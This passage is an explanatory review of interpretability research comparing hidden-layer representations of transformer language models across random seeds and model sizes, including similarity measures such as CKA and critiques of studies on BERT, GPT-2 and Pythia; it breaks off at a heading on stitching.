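# Differences between language models in their final layers, across random seeds, sizes and families

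## What is compared when two language models' layers are compared?

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It processes the text through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and a hundred or more in the largest. Each layer produces a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every position in the text. Two models trained separately produce different vectors, even when the training procedure was the same. They may still arrange texts in the same way, so that if the vectors for two news reports are close together in one model, they are also close together in the other. Researchers measure this similarity layer by layer, and several have reported that the early layers of two models are similar while the last layers differ most.

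The pattern matters to interpretability, the study of what the vectors inside a model represent. Much of that work examines one model at a time, and a finding about that model's late layers is less useful if other models' late layers are organized differently.

### From a token to a prediction

A decoder model, the kind behind GPT and Llama, first splits a text such as "The cat sat on the" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The explanation below of how the model then processes the last token, "the", follows the description of the architecture in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

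The token's entry in the embedding matrix supplies a starting vector of d numbers, where d is several hundred in small models and many thousands in large ones. This vector then goes through L blocks, each with two parts. The attention part takes a weighted mix of the vectors at this position and at earlier ones, and adds the result to the running vector. The feed-forward part multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers separately (these numbers are the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result again. Neither part overwrites anything, so the vector after the last block is a plain sum:

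h_L = embedding + everything the attention parts added + everything the feed-forward parts added

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and its value after a given block the hidden state.

Modern models also rescale the vector before each part uses it, and once more after the last block. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, the method in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After this final normalisation comes the output head, a matrix W_U with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole last step as

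p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

Each token's logit, a raw score, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In the example, "mat" should get a high logit.

Encoder models such as BERT use the same kind of blocks as decoders, but they attend to text on both sides of a position and are trained to predict masked tokens. An encoder's last hidden state is therefore used to predict the token at its own position, rather than the next token as in a decoder. Early transformers, including BERT, also apply normalisation at the end of each block, so the output of their last block already has a standard scale.

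The embedding matrix and the output head each hold one vector of d numbers per vocabulary token. The head is called tied if the developer uses a single matrix for both, and untied if the matrices are separate. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) traces tying to two 2017 papers and lists GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma among the models that use it. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. In Pythia, a family of research models, the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter version and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Larger models are more often untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as recent tied models, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied ones.

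Tying saves memory, but it also makes one vector serve as both a token's embedding and its row in the output head. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that in several untied models these two vectors are roughly at right angles. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) found that the shared matrix in a tied model ends up closer to the output heads of comparable untied models than to their embeddings.

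### Why the raw numbers do not match

Swapping neurons 5 and 9 in a feed-forward layer of a trained model, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Neuron 5 now does what neuron 9 did. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favour any ordering of the neurons, so comparing neuron 5 of one run with neuron 5 of another is meaningless.

Whole spaces can turn as well. Here are three inputs in a made-up model whose hidden states have only two dimensions, next to a second model that holds the same points turned by 90 degrees:

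| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| "dog" | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| "tax" | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |

None of the coordinates match, but "cat" and "dog" are one unit apart in both models, and "cat" and "tax" are √17 apart in both. If the next matrix in model B undoes the rotation, the two models compute the same function. Ferrando and colleagues show that in a network of two matrices, inserting a rotation after the first matrix and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged. This fails for the neurons inside a feed-forward part, because a non-linear function acts on each number separately. It works in the residual stream because every later part of the model takes its input from the stream through a normalisation and then a matrix, with no such function in between. RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its length, which a rotation does not change,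 and the learned factors can move into the matrix that follows. LayerNorm restricts the possible rotations slightly, because subtracting the mean singles out one direction.

A fair comparison should thus disregard rotations. Researchers have disagreed about whether it should disregard more since the first studies of image networks. Some hold that it should disregard any invertible linear map, including stretching and shearing, because the next matrix can undo those too. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trace this view to Raghu and colleagues and raise two objections. First, if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, as with 2,000 texts and 4,000 dimensions, an invertible linear map can carry almost any set of points onto any other, so a measure that disregards such maps gives every pair of models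 the same score. Second, they observed that the directions with the most variance are similar across separately trained networks, and a measure that disregards stretching misses this similarity. They add that training from the usual random starting weights is as likely to produce a rotated version of a network as the original, but not as likely to produce a stretched version.

### The steps of a comparison

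Every study of this kind makes the same few choices, and each choice can move the result.

1. Choose the inputs. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used 2,048 texts from a collection of web pages, mostly news. Others use single sentences, or sentences built to differ in one respect.
2. Choose the position. Wolfram and Schein keep only the vector at the last token of each text. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average the vectors over all ordinary tokens. Either way each text yields one vector, which also gets round the problem that two model families usually split a text into different tokens. But near the end of a decoder the last token's vector bears on one prediction, and the average blends the predictions at every position.
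3. Choose the layers. Where two models differ in depth, researchers pair layers by relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 goes with layer 16 of 32.
4. Run both models on the same inputs and stack the vectors into two matrices, X and Y. Row i of each belongs to input i. The two may have different numbers of columns.
5. Centre them, which means subtracting from each column its own mean, so that a constant offset shared by all inputs drops out.
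6. Compute a score from X and Y.

### Five ways to score

Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, is the most common measure in this literature. Kornblith and colleagues define it for centred matrices as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The matrix YᵀX has one entry for every pair of dimensions, one from each model, and the entry is large when the two rise and fall together over the inputs. The same numerator has a second reading that is easier to picture. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every two inputs; ‖YᵀX‖² is what one gets by multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the tables. It equals 1 for the two made-up models above and 0 when no dimension of one model varies linearly with any dimension of the other.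 Directions with more variance weigh more, so a few very large ones can settle the score.

Much of CKA's reputation comes from one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different random starting weights and asked, for each layer of one network, which layer of another was most similar. The most similar layer was the one at the same depth 99.3% of the time under linear CKA, 45.4% under linear regression, and 15.1% under the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older method. On transformers, all the measures did passably and CKA's lead mostly disappeared. The plain CKA formula also gives values that are too high when there are few inputs relative to dimensions, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points to a debiased version for that case.

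Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two sets of distances, usually by rank, so that only their order counts. A set of 2,048 texts gives about 2.1 million pairs. Most of these pairs are far apart, and the score mainly reflects the coarse layout of the texts.

Mutual k-NN compares only close neighbours. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each model, calculates the share that the two models have in common, and averages this over all inputs. In an example from Wolfram and Schein with k = 10, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, models from two different companies, shared 7 of the 10 neighbours for a text about ice climbing. Two unrelated arrangements of 2,048 texts would share about 0.5% of neighbours, a score of 0.005, so even a score of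 0.2 is far above chance.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set of vectors closest to the other, and scores what is left over:

distance(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

A distance of zero means a perfect match. The distance has no fixed upper limit unless both matrices are first scaled to norm 1, which puts its square between 0 and 2 (*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, 2021). The basic form needs vectors with the same number of dimensions. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, reduces both sets to the same number of principal components before aligning them.

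Linear predictivity allows any linear map, not just rotations. It fits a map W from X to Y on some of the inputs and measures how well XW predicts Y on the rest. The result depends on the direction of prediction, so a large model may predict a small one well even when the reverse prediction is poor.

The table, based on Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al., shows which changes to a model's vectors leave each score unchanged. Reordering the dimensions changes none of the five scores.

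| Measure | What it compares | Unchanged by rotation or reflection? | Unchanged by one overall scale factor? | Unchanged by other invertible linear maps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | dot products between inputs | yes | yes | no |
| RSA | order of distances between inputs | yes with Euclidean distance, not exactly with correlation distance | yes | no |
| Mutual k-NN (cosine distance) | sets of nearest neighbours | yes | yes | no |
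| Procrustes | positions after the best rotation | yes | only if both matrices first get the same norm | no |
| Linear predictivity | predictions on held-out inputs | yes | yes | yes for the predicting model, no for the predicted one |

Scores from different rows are not on a common scale, so a CKA of 0.6 cannot be compared with a mutual k-NN of 0.3. Wu and Khosla avoided this problem by using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby pairs. On web text, their 16 models agreed more on the overall arrangement of sentences than on which sentences were close together, with an average correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs and about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods.

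All five measures compare hidden states. Klabunde and colleagues use the term functional similarity for agreement between two models' outputs. Models with similar outputs may reach them through dissimilar hidden states, and hidden states that score as similar may still lead to different outputs. Stitching tests hidden states by their effect on output. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) feed the hidden states of one model's early layers, through a small learned map, into the later layers of another and measure how much worse the combined model predicts.

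### Across models, across all pairs of layers, and within one model

A study can compare layer 1 of model A with layer 1 of model B, layer 2 with layer 2, and so on, and then plot similarity against depth. If the models differ most in their final layers, the curve is lowest there.

Other studies score every layer of A against every layer of B and show the result as a heatmap, with one model's layers along each side. Wolfram and Schein did this for pairs drawn from 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found a bright diagonal in every pair, meaning a layer's best match in another model tends to sit at a similar relative depth. But the last layer of A can have the last layer of B as its best match and still match it poorly. The 99.3% in the test of Kornblith and colleagues also doesn't measure how closely the matched layers resemble each other.

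A heatmap can also compare the layers of a single model with each other. Brown and colleagues did this for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model using linear CKA, and the layers fell into three groups: the first three layers, the middle layers, and the final layer on its own. An isolated final layer means that the last block changes the hidden state much more than the blocks before it. Two models' final layers could still be similar, since both models might make the same large change. In a heatmap between two models, only the corner cell compares one model's final layer with the other's.

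### Three things called "the final layer"

The first candidate is the output of the last block, h_L. Below, "final layer" means h_L unless a study uses the term differently. Wolfram and Schein take their vectors at the end of each block, so their last one is h_L.

Some studies take the vector after the final normalisation rather than before it. The two vectors are closely related but can give different similarity scores. Normalisation divides each input's vector by its own size, which removes differences in length between inputs. This matters for linear CKA, which gives long vectors more weight than short ones. Normalisation then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and four of the five measures are sensitive to such rescaling in either model. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues omits the normalisation step from its equation for the output head. Wu and Khosla warn that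 the last point on their layer-by-layer curves may not match their main results, because that point and the "penultimate" state used for the main results differ by a normalisation step. In work on image classifiers, "penultimate layer" often means the last hidden state before the classifier, which is the final layer in the sense used here.

Unlike a coordinate of a hidden state, each logit belongs to a particular token, so the logits of two models with the same vocabulary can be compared number by number without allowing for rotation. Allowing for it would be a mistake. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores the order of coordinates would rate two models as equivalent even if each gave 100% probability to a different answer. Agreement between logits is functional similarity, and it does not show whether the hidden states behind them are similar.

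### The claim and its proposed explanations

The exact claim is that the hidden states of two separately trained transformer language models, compared at the same relative depth, are highly similar in the early layers and least similar at the final layer. Brown and colleagues found high similarity in the first layers of Pythia models of different sizes. Wolfram and Schein credit a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu) with finding that early layers were more alike between models than later ones. Lower similarity in later layers doesn't establish that similarity is lowest at the final layer, though retellings often confuse the two.

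Researchers have proposed three explanations for the low similarity scores between models' late layers. The first is that each model learns its output head together with its last hidden states, so two models can have those states in different forms and still make nearly the same predictions. The second is that early layers do general work, such as joining pieces of words, while late layers hold features tied to a particular training objective, and these features may differ between training runs. The third is that a property of the vectors in late layers, such as a few directions with very high variance, may lower the scores even where the models are similar.

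## Do final layers differ most between training runs with different random seeds?

A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in seed have the same architecture, tokenizer, training text and length of training, so any difference between their layers comes from chance. Comparisons between model sizes or families include this chance difference plus others, so comparing seeds first isolates the effect of chance.

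BERT models trained with different random seeds seem to differ more in their later layers than in their early ones. Evidence for decoder models is scarcer and less direct, and some of it suggests that the middle layers differ most.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam and colleagues (2022) trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. Each has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared these models layer by layer. Their main set of inputs was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens, so that each text had one vector per layer. Then, for a given layer and pair of models, they looked for a function g that turns the first model's vectors X into the second model's vectors Y, and measured the distance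 left over:

distance = ‖g(X) − Y‖

The function g is a small neural network that can always run backwards. Each of its layers splits a vector into two parts, a and b. It passes a on unchanged and replaces b with

b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

where s and t are learned functions. Anyone who has a and b′ can recover b, because a is still available to feed into s and t. Such a map can bend and stretch a space but can't discard information. It is more permissive than the rotation in Procrustes alignment or the linear map in linear predictivity, so a difference that survives it is harder to dismiss as a mere difference in coordinates.

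With all 25 models, the distance left after alignment was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 across layers 7 to 12. Ren and colleagues suggest that the early layers learn low-level features that many texts share, while the deeper layers learn semantic features with several plausible interpretations. They did not test this explanation directly. Fine-tuning the models on a task made the deep layers differ more.

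The rise covers the whole second half of the network. When Ren and colleagues compared different layers, similarity changed gradually with depth, and the last layer resembled the seventh. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found that the final layer was dissimilar to all the others. The BERT result therefore supports the claim that later layers differ more between seeds, with the maximum near the end, but it doesn't suggest that anything special happens in the last block.

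### Can these distances be compared across layers?

The main weakness of this result is that the distances are in raw units. If the sentence vectors of layer 3 typically lay 0.2 from their average, and those of layer 12 lay 0.6 from theirs (made-up numbers), an alignment that missed by a tenth of the spread would leave a distance of 0.02 in layer 3 and 0.06 in layer 12, even though the two models matched equally well in both layers.

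Dividing by the spread would remove the problem:

relative distance = ‖g(X) − Y‖ / ‖Y − mean(Y)‖

This ratio is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when g does no better than always guessing the average vector. Ren and colleagues report the raw distance for each layer, without this division. Scale alone could explain their result only if the last layer's sentence vectors were about three times as spread out as those of the first six layers.

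BERT's architecture makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Normalisation at the end of each BERT block gives every token's vector a standard size, apart from learned factors that differ between layers. Averaging over the tokens in a sentence then shrinks the vector, and shrinks it more when the tokens' vectors point in different directions, because they partly cancel. The amount of shrinkage can also differ between layers, for example between layer 3 and layer 12.

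The same caution applies to their finding that attention differs far less between seeds than hidden states do. The distances for what they call attention weights were roughly flat across layers, at 0.0002 to 0.0004, about a hundred times smaller than those for hidden states. If these weights are the shares of attention that a token gives to the tokens of its text, they sum to 1 and most of them are small, so two quite different sets of weights can still be a short distance apart. The factor of a hundred therefore doesn't show that attention is a hundred times more similar between seeds.

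On the MNLI training sentences, Ren and colleagues report a distance of 0.100 for linear regression and 0.055 for a variant of canonical correlation analysis, which is also linear. This is odd, because linear regression by definition finds the linear map with the smallest distance on the data used to fit it. Some difference in centring, scaling or fitting must explain the result. Their own invertible network had a smaller distance than both, at 0.052 on the training sentences and 0.046 on the test sentences, but the spread around the test figure was 0.034. The distance evidently varies a lot between individual pairs of seeds, which matters because the whole contrast between early and late layers is about 0.04.

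The rise through six successive layers, found in 25 models under a very flexible alignment, is still the most direct evidence on the question, and none of these caveats makes it wrong. But it needs to be checked with a second measure that has a known scale. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* applied three such measures to five pairs of BERT seeds, but its aim was to test the measures.

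### Individual neurons in GPT-2

BERT is an encoder, and a result for it may not hold for decoders like GPT.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur from seed to seed. They used five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in the first model, they found the neuron in every other model whose activations correlated best with it. Some high correlations will turn up by luck among tens of thousands of candidates, so they also computed the best correlation after mixing the neurons of each layer at random. The difference is the excess correlation:

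excess(i) = average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

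Models trained from two seeds can write the same information into the residual stream while distributing the computation differently among their neurons, so these low shares do not mean that hidden states differ by 95% or more. Rotation-invariant measures such as linear CKA would then give a high similarity score even if no single neuron in one model had a counterpart in the other.

A neuron's best match in another seed tended to be at a similar depth, and the kinds of universal neuron changed with depth. Those that respond to a particular word or word piece were mostly in the first two layers, and those that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons were what Gurnee and colleagues call prediction neurons, or variants of them.

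They identified prediction and suppression neurons from the weights. A neuron adds a fixed vector w_out, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so W_U · w_out approximates its direct effect on the logit of every vocabulary token. Most neurons' effects are spread over the vocabulary, but a prediction neuron mainly raises the logits of a coherent group of tokens. One such neuron raises the logits of the integers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a group.

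The distribution of these neurons over the layers was very similar in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but near the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. GPT-2's tied output head might have produced this pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same distribution.

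This complicates the BERT results, because the late layers of different GPT-2 seeds do similar kinds of work in the same order. A plausible reason is that the effects of late neurons are tied to the vocabulary, which is identical in every seed. But similar work doesn't guarantee similar hidden states. Two runs may have the same number of suppression neurons in the last layer and use them on different tokens or in different contexts.

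A final hidden state can vary with little effect on which token the model ranks highest. In GPT-2 medium, for example, one neuron in the last layer has large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the final hidden state grew larger, the final normalisation divided by a larger number, and all the logits moved closer together. The ranking of the correct next token hardly changed, but the model's predictions became less certain. GPT-2 small has a similar neuron. If models trained with different seeds differ in how strongly they use this mechanism, their final layers could differ considerably before normalisation and much less after it.

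### Attention heads and the residual stream

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained decoders from many more seeds. They used 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each configuration of 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 seeds for each of two 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small.

Bali and colleagues mainly studied attention heads. An attention part contains several heads, and each head computes a table of how much every token attends to the tokens before it. These tables refer to tokens rather than dimensions, so they can be compared directly between seeds. For each head, Bali and colleagues searched the same layer of each other seed for the head with the most similar table, using cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities over all other seeds.

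The middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the final layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, stability was generally lowest at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer of the other seed's model raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern across layers. Longer prompts lowered stability, while training with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights from growing large, raised it in the deeper models.

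In these models, the attention heads in the last layer are not the ones that differ most between seeds. Ren and colleagues saw no dip in the middle of BERT, but they measured a different quantity in a different kind of model.

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream between seeds at each layer, which is close to the comparison this question requires. They used a version of CKA based on a non-linear similarity between inputs, and concluded that the stream is consistently more stable across seeds than the heads that feed into it. Three details limit what we can conclude from this about the final layer.

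- They took the residual stream after the attention part of each block. In the last block, this leaves out the final feed-forward part, where Gurnee and colleagues found the sudden shift to suppression neurons. The last point is therefore not the final layer as defined above.
- The stream's score is a CKA value and the heads' score is a cosine between attention tables. The two are not on one scale, so "more stable" is less secure than it sounds.
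- Their conclusion is about the stream as a whole, compared with the heads. They don't claim that its similarity is lowest, or highest, at any particular depth.

A fuller test could use the public models from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025), which released 50 training runs of Pythia, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints throughout training. Bali and colleagues describe that work as mainly about the stability of benchmark performance and of particular linguistic features that small classifiers can detect in the hidden states. Measuring that stability is different from measuring how similar layer 12 is in two seeds, because a classifier may find verb tense equally well in both even if most of the other information in their hidden states is arranged differently.

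### How far the outputs diverge

The PolyPythias runs have, however, supported a detailed comparison of outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, gave the same contexts to different seeds and compared the probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token))

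The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", the model from one seed gives "mat" a probability of 80% and "rug" 20%, while the model from another seed gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is then 0.8 · log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. Both models rank "mat" as the most likely token, so their accuracy would be the same here.

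Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds at each of the five sizes, 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and checkpoints from before the first training step to step 128,000. Agreement between seeds didn't simply improve with training. It went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost constant | giving every token about the same probability |
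| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | reproducing overall token frequencies, mostly without regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | starting to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | rises slowly, mainly in the larger models | using earlier context increasingly well |

Surprisingly, models trained with different seeds move apart in the third phase, even though every model's predictions keep improving. They all approach the true distribution of text, but their errors differ. Models agree more easily when their predictions are based only on how common each token is than when they also depend on what the context implies.

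The fourth phase begins as in-context learning rises, meaning that the models benefit more from text further back. Fehlauer and colleagues connect this to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The only evidence for this link is the timing. They also warn that Pythia's learning rate is still increasing during the early phases, which may affect the sharp changes there.

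Larger models converged again faster in the last phase of training. The smallest models hardly converged again, and ended training about as far apart as they began, when all of them gave nearly uniform predictions. The largest model in the study had only 410 million parameters, so it is an open question whether the trend continues in models with billions of parameters.

The disagreement also varied by token. Seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than before training. A regression on frequency, part of speech and model size together supported the same conclusions. The divergence was about 0.06 for the "'t" that ends words like "don't" and 2.87 for "LEY", a fragment of a word in capitals. Seeds also agreed well on tokens that were very easy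 for the trained model to predict, but among harder tokens, difficulty had little effect on agreement.

The pattern in Pythia was broadly the same on ordinary text as when the models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The later divergence and slow reconvergence also appear in the BERT seeds that Sellam and colleagues released, though these have too few early checkpoints to check for the first two phases.

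### From outputs back to the final layer

Only the final normalisation, the output head and the softmax lie between the final layer and these probabilities. If seed B's normalised final states and output head were exact copies of seed A's under the same rotation, the two models would give identical probabilities for every token. They don't, so the match between their final states and heads can't be that exact, and it must be worse where the divergence is large. If the hidden states behave like the outputs, two seeds should have more similar final states before a function word than before a rare noun. The similarity score for the final layer would then depend on which tokens a researcher measured.

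However, output divergence can't show that the final layer is the least similar one. Fehlauer and colleagues compared distributions over tokens, which the hidden states of earlier layers don't directly produce, so there are no scores for those layers to compare with the last layer's. The disagreement may also start early. If layer 5 represents an ambiguous sentence differently in two models trained with different seeds, the difference can carry through the later layers to the output, where it can be measured but not traced back to layer 5.

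Agreement between two seeds' outputs also doesn't show that their hidden states are similar. If one seed's final states are stretched along some directions and its output head compensates, linear CKA will detect a difference that KL divergence does not. Conversely, a small shift in the final state along a low-variance direction may greatly change the probability of a rare token while hardly affecting CKA.

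### Why a stable layer pattern is not a match

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) study models that train on formal logic before ordinary text. To check that their results did not depend on the seed, they trained 14-layer models on 10 billion tokens, with three seeds each. For every model, they computed the CKA between each pair of its own layers, then correlated these values across seeds. The average correlation was above 0.99 in all four training conditions, and the CKA values differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

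It is tempting to conclude that the seeds have nearly identical hidden states. But every CKA value in those tables compares a model with itself. Here is a made-up case with two models, two layers and hidden states of a single number:

| Input | Model A, layer 1 | Model A, layer 2 | Model B, layer 1 | Model B, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "dog" | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| "tax" | −2 | −4 | 1 | 2 |

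In both models, layer 2 is layer 1 multiplied by two, so the CKA between the layers is 1 and the two within-model tables are identical. But model A groups "cat" with "dog", while model B groups "cat" with "tax", and the CKA between the two models is only 0.25 at either layer.

Within-model CKA values don't determine how similar two models are to each other. Let X and Y be model A's hidden states at any two layers, with one row per input. Suppose model B's are PX and PY, where the matrix P shuffles the inputs in the same way at every layer. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix, (PX)ᵀ(PY) = XᵀY, so all of B's within-model CKA values equal A's, however much the shuffle changes the similarity between A and B. Models trained on the same text from different seeds won't differ by such a shuffle, but we could not detect it from the within-model tables if they did.

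A high correlation between such tables is also fairly easy to obtain. Each block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so neighbouring layers tend to be more similar than distant ones in any transformer. Much of the 0.99 correlation may come from this shared pattern. The seeds in three of the four conditions were also not fully independent, because Cheng and colleagues kept the transformer blocks from the earlier training on symbolic data and re-randomised only the embeddings and the output head. The fourth condition, which started from random weights throughout, had a correlation of 0.996, so the result doesn't depend on the shared blocks, but only this condition compares fully independent seeds.

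The appendix establishes that the amount of change from layer to layer is reproducible across seeds. If one seed's last block strongly alters the hidden states, another seed's probably does too. The resulting hidden states may or may not be similar.

Cheng and colleagues computed CKA between different models, but not between seeds of one recipe. They compared the ordinary model with the models given symbolic pre-training, after all of them had trained on about 100 billion tokens of the same text. For the model that started with logic, they single out layers 4 to 9 as having low similarity. These two models began from different weights and the logic model had trained on extra data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the starting point from that of training. Still, the largest difference they highlight is in the middle of the network, as it was for the attention heads that Bali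 and colleagues studied.

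## Do final layers differ most between sizes of one model family?

Developers of a model family usually train the same kind of transformer at several sizes, with the same tokenizer and mostly the same text. Larger versions have wider hidden states, more layers or both. Each size also starts from its own random weights, so differences between two sizes reflect chance as well as size.

The answer so far depends on the model family and the method used to compare layers. One study found that the early layers of different sizes of Pythia are highly similar. A study of Gemma 2, which used a different method, found the best match between sizes in the middle layers and much lower scores near both ends. Neither study gives a number for how well two final layers match.

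### Pythia from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters

Pythia suits this comparison because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, as Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) note in *Tending Towards Stability*. Brown and colleagues compared the versions with 1, 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state after every block for sequences of 1,024 tokens, treated each token position as a separate input, and averaged debiased CKA over 1,000 batches.

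The first layers of the 6.9-billion-parameter model were highly similar to those of the three smaller models, and its middle layers matched those of the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models well. Brown and colleagues had seen groups of similar layers inside the largest model. The same grouping appeared between models, so layers from different groups had low similarity scores. Brown and colleagues present the scores as heatmaps and describe the early and middle layers in the text, but they don't describe how well the final layers match. Their results support the view that early layers are similar across sizes, but they don't establish that similarity is lowest in the final layers.

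They also state that early similarity holds from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, but their heatmaps for models below 1 billion compare each model only with itself.

The 2.8-billion model was an exception. Its middle layers scored low against those of every other model with at least 1 billion parameters, and its group of similar early layers had two members instead of three. This exception didn't show up in performance, since Pythia models predict text better with each increase in size. Brown and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention heads, which use vectors of 80 numbers in this model, 256 in the 1-billion model, and 128 in the 1.4- and 6.9-billion models. The 70-, 160- and 410-million versions have heads of 64 numbers, so comparing them with the larger models would be an easy check. Training the 2.8-billion model again with a different seed would be another, because a single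 run can't show whether the architecture or the run itself was responsible. Either way, the clearest difference between sizes that Brown and colleagues describe is in the middle of the network.

Width can also affect a similarity score. Wu and Khosla report that when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for width and layer selection, the apparent rise in global similarity with model scale largely disappeared, but the rise in shared nearest neighbours remained. Ranking pairs of Pythia sizes by CKA is therefore risky. Comparing CKA across layers within one pair is safer, because a model's hidden states have the same width at every layer.

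### Why the first layers agree

Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers agree because models of every size must first do detokenization. A tokenizer often splits text in places that don't match units of meaning, and early neurons turn the pieces into something more useful. Some respond strongly to compounds such as "birthday party". Brown and colleagues call this explanation plausible but did not test it.

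A simpler explanation is also possible. In the first layers, few blocks have added anything to the token's embedding. If two models both represent a token mainly by its identity, both will place every "the" close to every other "the". This alone would give a high CKA over token positions.

Wu and Khosla's results favour the simpler explanation for the first layer. They gave one model intact sentences and another model either paraphrases or the same words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases. Detokenization depends on word order, so it can't explain much of this agreement. In later layers, paraphrases aligned better than scrambled sentences. At the penultimate layer, RSA was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 for paraphrases and 0.22 for scrambled sentences.

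These results cover 16 models from several families, and averaging over tokens hides some of the effect of word order. They also don't rule out detokenization in Pythia's second and third layers, which are in the same early group as the first layer.

### Feeding one model's hidden states into another

CKA does not measure whether one model could use another's hidden states. Brown and colleagues tested this with stitching, but on models other than Pythia.

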